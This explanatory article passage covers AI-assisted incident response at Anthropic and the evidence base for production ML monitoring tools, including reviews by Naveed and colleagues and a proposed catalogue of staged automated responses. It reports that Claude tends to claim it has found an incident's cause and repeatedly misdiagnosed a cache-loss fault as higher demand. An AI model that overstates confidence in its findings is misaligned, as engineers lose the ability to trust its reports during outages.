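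On New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. It traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, which belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 created at about the same time. Claude concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and not called the team that deals with account abuse.

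Claude did much worse on a fault that occurs often at Anthropic. The servers store intermediate calculations for text they have processed. If they lose this store, they repeat the work for many conversations at once. A graph then shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Every time Palcuie asked about this pattern, Claude blamed higher demand and recommended more servers, although the lost store had caused the extra load. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's instructions helped with this fault but not with other cases where Claude confused cause and effect.

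If software had acted on that diagnosis, it would have added servers and left the fault in place. By the rule above, the alarm was real, but the response was unlikely to end the fault. Anthropic's two accounts may differ in tone because a mistake about missing tests wastes some of an engineer's time, while a mistake about live servers can prolong an outage for millions of people. Palcuie also expects models to keep improving, so newer ones may already be better at this.

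A model can be useful without being certain. Palcuie gives Claude a list of recent changes and the time an incident began, and Claude quickly picks out changes that might be responsible. Claude tends to say it has found the cause, but Palcuie treats its answers as possibilities. If a suspected change is easy to reverse, engineers can roll it back and see whether the errors fall, so a wrong guess does little harm.

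The main long-term objection to automated responses is that engineers learn from routine incidents. Kalache (2026) argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that people are less prepared for the hard cases when software resolves the easy ones. If five engineers share 50 incidents a year, each handles ten. If software resolves 90% of them, each handles one, and it is likely to be difficult. Palcuie has the same worry about junior staff, and adds that engineers who no longer suffer from repeated faults have less reason to prevent them. Practice exercises could replace some of the lost experience, but a company would have to set aside time for them.

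### How much of this has evidence behind it

Few developers of monitoring tools have tested them on live systems and published the results. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers and company websites. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled one, and nine reported one in live use. Most of the sources without an evaluation were websites for monitoring products. For example, the monitoring company Sentry advertises 20–30% faster incident resolution without a formal evaluation to support this. Buyers have little way to tell whether a tool works well without a published evaluation, although it may.

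Most automated responses in the review either blocked or masked unacceptable output, mainly from generative AI, or retrained a model, mainly in older kinds of machine learning. Both usually carry out a fixed action without first finding the cause of the problem. The review may understate the use of rollback, because companies often build it into their release software rather than their monitoring tools.

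Naveed and colleagues found that detection and alerting were largely automatic, while people still did most of the work of choosing what to monitor and finding causes. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by much of the same team, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) described automated monitoring solutions as scarce. The sources for the two reviews were selected differently, so the contrast is weak evidence of progress. In the 2026 review, the most commonly reported difficulty was finding the component responsible for a fault. It was mentioned in 31 sources, and few tools directly helped with it. None of the sources monitored the whole system from incoming data to the effect on users. Nirujan and colleagues similarly found that the tools in their 44 studies rarely connected warnings from live systems to the people and records needed to act on them.

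The 2026 review proposes a catalogue that matches each cause of a fault to a response, such as isolating a bad data source or switching to a fallback. A new response would begin as a recommendation to an engineer, then run with the engineer's approval, and become automatic only after it had proved correct. Engineers would also measure how often the fault returned and whether the response caused problems elsewhere.

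Real faults are too rare to provide that proof quickly. By the rule of three, a response must handle about 60 real faults without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it goes wrong in fewer than 5% of them. At one fault a month, that would take five years. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing diagnosis by deliberately introducing faults, such as corrupted data or a failed server, and the same exercises could test responses. A team that staged two a week would reach 60 in about seven months, although planned faults may be easier to handle than unforeseen ones.
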